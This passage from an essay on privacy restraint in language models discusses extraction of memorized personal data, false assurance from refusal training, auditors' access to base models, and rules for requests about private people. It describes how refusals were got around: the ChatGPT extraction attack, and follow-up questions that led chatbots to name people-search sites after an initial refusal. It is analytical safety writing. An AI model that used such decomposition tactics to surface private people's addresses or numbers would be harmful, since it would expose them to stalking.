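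A more serious worry is that restraint may not carry over to a developer's next model. Deniz and colleagues tested several OpenAI models in a 2026 version of their assessment. The table compares the models' scores for withholding personal details listed in the prompt with their scores for resisting attempts to extract Enron email addresses. Higher scores are better, and the last column shows results for prompts containing five examples.

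| Model | Details in the prompt | Enron addresses | Enron addresses, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 99.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.9 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-120B | 100.0 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-20B | 98.9 | 28.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-5 withheld details in the prompt nearly as well as GPT-4o but gave out far more Enron addresses. Deniz and colleagues found the same weakness in versions of Grok and in Gemini 3.

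Part of the gap may come from guessing, since a more capable model may guess more of the addresses correctly. OpenAI may also have decided that addresses that have been public for years don't need protecting. Either way, the newer model more often supplies an email address when asked.

These results show that developers have to budget for restraint again with each new model and test it on data the model has memorized. Since GPT-4o scored well, the results don't establish that restraint is impossible or too expensive to teach.

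### False assurance

A model that rarely reveals training data can give its developer too much confidence. ChatGPT was the least private model Nasr and colleagues studied, although it had looked unusually private. They compare such hidden weaknesses to software bugs that go unnoticed for decades, and warn against training and deploying language models "for any privacy-sensitive applications without extreme safeguards".

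Nasr and colleagues consider alignment a promising way to deal with vulnerabilities in general, but they warn that it is not enough to prevent privacy risks in the worst case. This warning applies to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records and opens it to the public because the model refuses to discuss patients. The warning gives the hospital a reason to add other safeguards or keep the model private, but not to leave out the refusals.

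False assurance does harm by leading developers to weaken other protections. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 private phone numbers, and ordinary use reveals 100 of them. The developer adds refusal training, which reduces this to 10. Encouraged by the result, the developer spends less on data cleaning, and the next model memorizes 3,000 numbers. If refusals work as well as before, ordinary use now reveals 30, still far fewer than the original 100. A developer who measures only ordinary use would conclude that the new model is safer than the original, even though an attacker who gets around the refusals can now reach three times as many numbers.

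A developer can avoid this risk by basing its data-cleaning target on tests of the base model, where refusals can't affect the result. It should also test what the finished model reveals under attack. The same risk arises with other protections, such as the exact-match filter that Ippolito and colleagues tested.

Training restraint can also weaken differential privacy. The privacy guarantee survives further training only if that training is also differentially private or doesn't use the protected records again. Using patients' records to teach a model to avoid their names, without differential privacy, breaks this condition. Developers can keep the guarantee by teaching the model to refuse with invented records instead. Combining restraint training with differential privacy also backfired in a single test by Szep and colleagues.

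The premise that restraint does no harm to other protections is therefore true only if developers take these precautions. They can take them, but refusal training does not require it.

### Auditors, rightsholders and the people in the data

The training that stops a stranger from extracting a phone number also stops an auditor, an author who suspects that a model has memorized a novel, and the number's owner. This already appears to be happening. Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT rarely completed passages it had memorized, and concluded that outsiders would find it difficult to evaluate the model's privacy without also having access to its base model, which OpenAI had not published.

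Outsiders also need something to compare the output with. In early August 2023, several people independently discovered the weakness behind the ChatGPT attack, but they did not realize that the strange text ChatGPT produced was training data. Nasr and colleagues had also missed this at first, and could confirm it only because they had a large collection of web text to search.

Rightsholders also have difficulty proving that a model trained on their work. Habernal points out that membership inference can provide evidence of this but not definitive proof, particularly when researchers know little about the developer's training data.

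Developers can answer much of this objection by testing what a model has memorized separately from what it reveals to users. They can give auditors the base model and a way to search the training data, or run the auditors' tests themselves and publish the results. Leaving the public chatbot easy to extract from would be a poor substitute, because anyone, not only auditors, could then extract people's personal information.

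However, anyone can test an unrestrained chatbot, while only people the developer admits can test an unreleased base model. An author may need a court order to get access. Ordinary chat training probably accounts for much of outsiders' lost ability to test for memorized text, so abandoning deliberate restraint would restore only part of it. It would be better to accept refusals as evidence of privacy only if outsiders can test the base model.

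### Who is asking

A model usually can't verify who is using it, so users can easily get around a rule that depends on their identity. A more practical rule is to withhold certain kinds of information about private people, such as home addresses and personal phone numbers, unless the user supplied them. How well that works depends on the case.

When Matt Novak of Gizmodo asked ChatGPT for his own phone number, it gave him one he had stopped using a few years earlier, along with an old address. Both seem to have come from an online PDF of a records request he made to a US government agency in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one for a different Matt Novak. Grok identified that he was asking about himself but refused, even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death.

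Grok's refusal was right, because a stranger could have typed the same thing. The real owner loses little, since people generally know their own phone numbers. They may want to know whether the model has memorized the number. The model should explain that its refusal doesn't answer that question and refer them to the developer, which can check their identity and then run a test like Staufer's. That test needs the model's probabilities, which users can't normally see in a chat. The model should not claim that it holds nothing about them, because it has no reliable way to check.

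A reporter who asks how a minister voted, or what gifts the minister declared, should get an answer. These facts are personal data, but they concern a public role, and people publish them so that others can discuss them. A rule that restricts certain kinds of information would still let the model share these facts, whereas a rule that blocks all questions about a named person would let an official conceal an entire record by making a privacy request. An official's home address is a harder case, since it may matter if the law requires a councillor to live in the district. The model can help the reporter check the official register without reciting the address from memory. The register is also a better source for a published story, as Novak's outdated address shows.

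An auditor measuring memorization should not get special treatment in the chat, because an attacker can claim to be an auditor. Auditors should instead test the base model outside the public service, with the developer's permission, and use more than one method. When Nasr and colleagues compared two methods on the largest GPT-Neo model, the standard completion test missed a quarter of the memorized sequences that their attack extracted (618 of 2,417). Auditors must also test the finished chatbot to learn what its users can get from it.

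The rule works less well against a stalker who splits one question into several. Each request may look harmless, and by the time the model refuses one, its earlier answers may already have given the stalker enough information. Sherman's test showed part of this problem. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all initially refused to provide "someone's home address". Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Gemini named people-search websites, while ChatGPT described only the types of source until Sherman asked for names. The test was mild because Sherman never said whose address it was. Reverse lookups can work too. Gemini wouldn't give Novak's phone number, but it identified him as the owner when he typed in a number that he shares freely.

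A model can limit the damage by judging the conversation as a whole. It should normally explain how property records work, since this is useful to house buyers and historians, but it should be more careful if the same user has just asked for a particular person's home address. This restraint slows the stalker's search but can't reliably prevent it, because the stalker can start a new conversation, in which the model may not see the earlier questions, or use another company's chatbot. The company can detect some of this by monitoring accounts, but it can't see what the stalker asks elsewhere.

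If an agent declines to recall a memorized address but then finds the same address online, the person is no safer. Still, Sherman's account of public records suggests that the user's ability to run the same search isn't enough reason for the agent to answer. A record in a filing cabinet is public, but to read it, somebody has to know roughly where the person lives, go to the right office and ask. Once a data broker has put it online under the person's name, anyone can buy it from anywhere. An agent reduces the effort further because it can search many sources and combine what it finds.

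The agent should therefore apply the same rule to what it finds as to what it recalls. It can look up a pharmacy's phone number or use an address the user has supplied, but it should not search for a private person's home address on request. This is consistent with OpenAI's stated policy of training its models to refuse requests for private information "even if that data exists online". Yet ChatGPT gave Novak his old address, apparently from a public PDF. Training that covered only memorized data would not have affected that answer.
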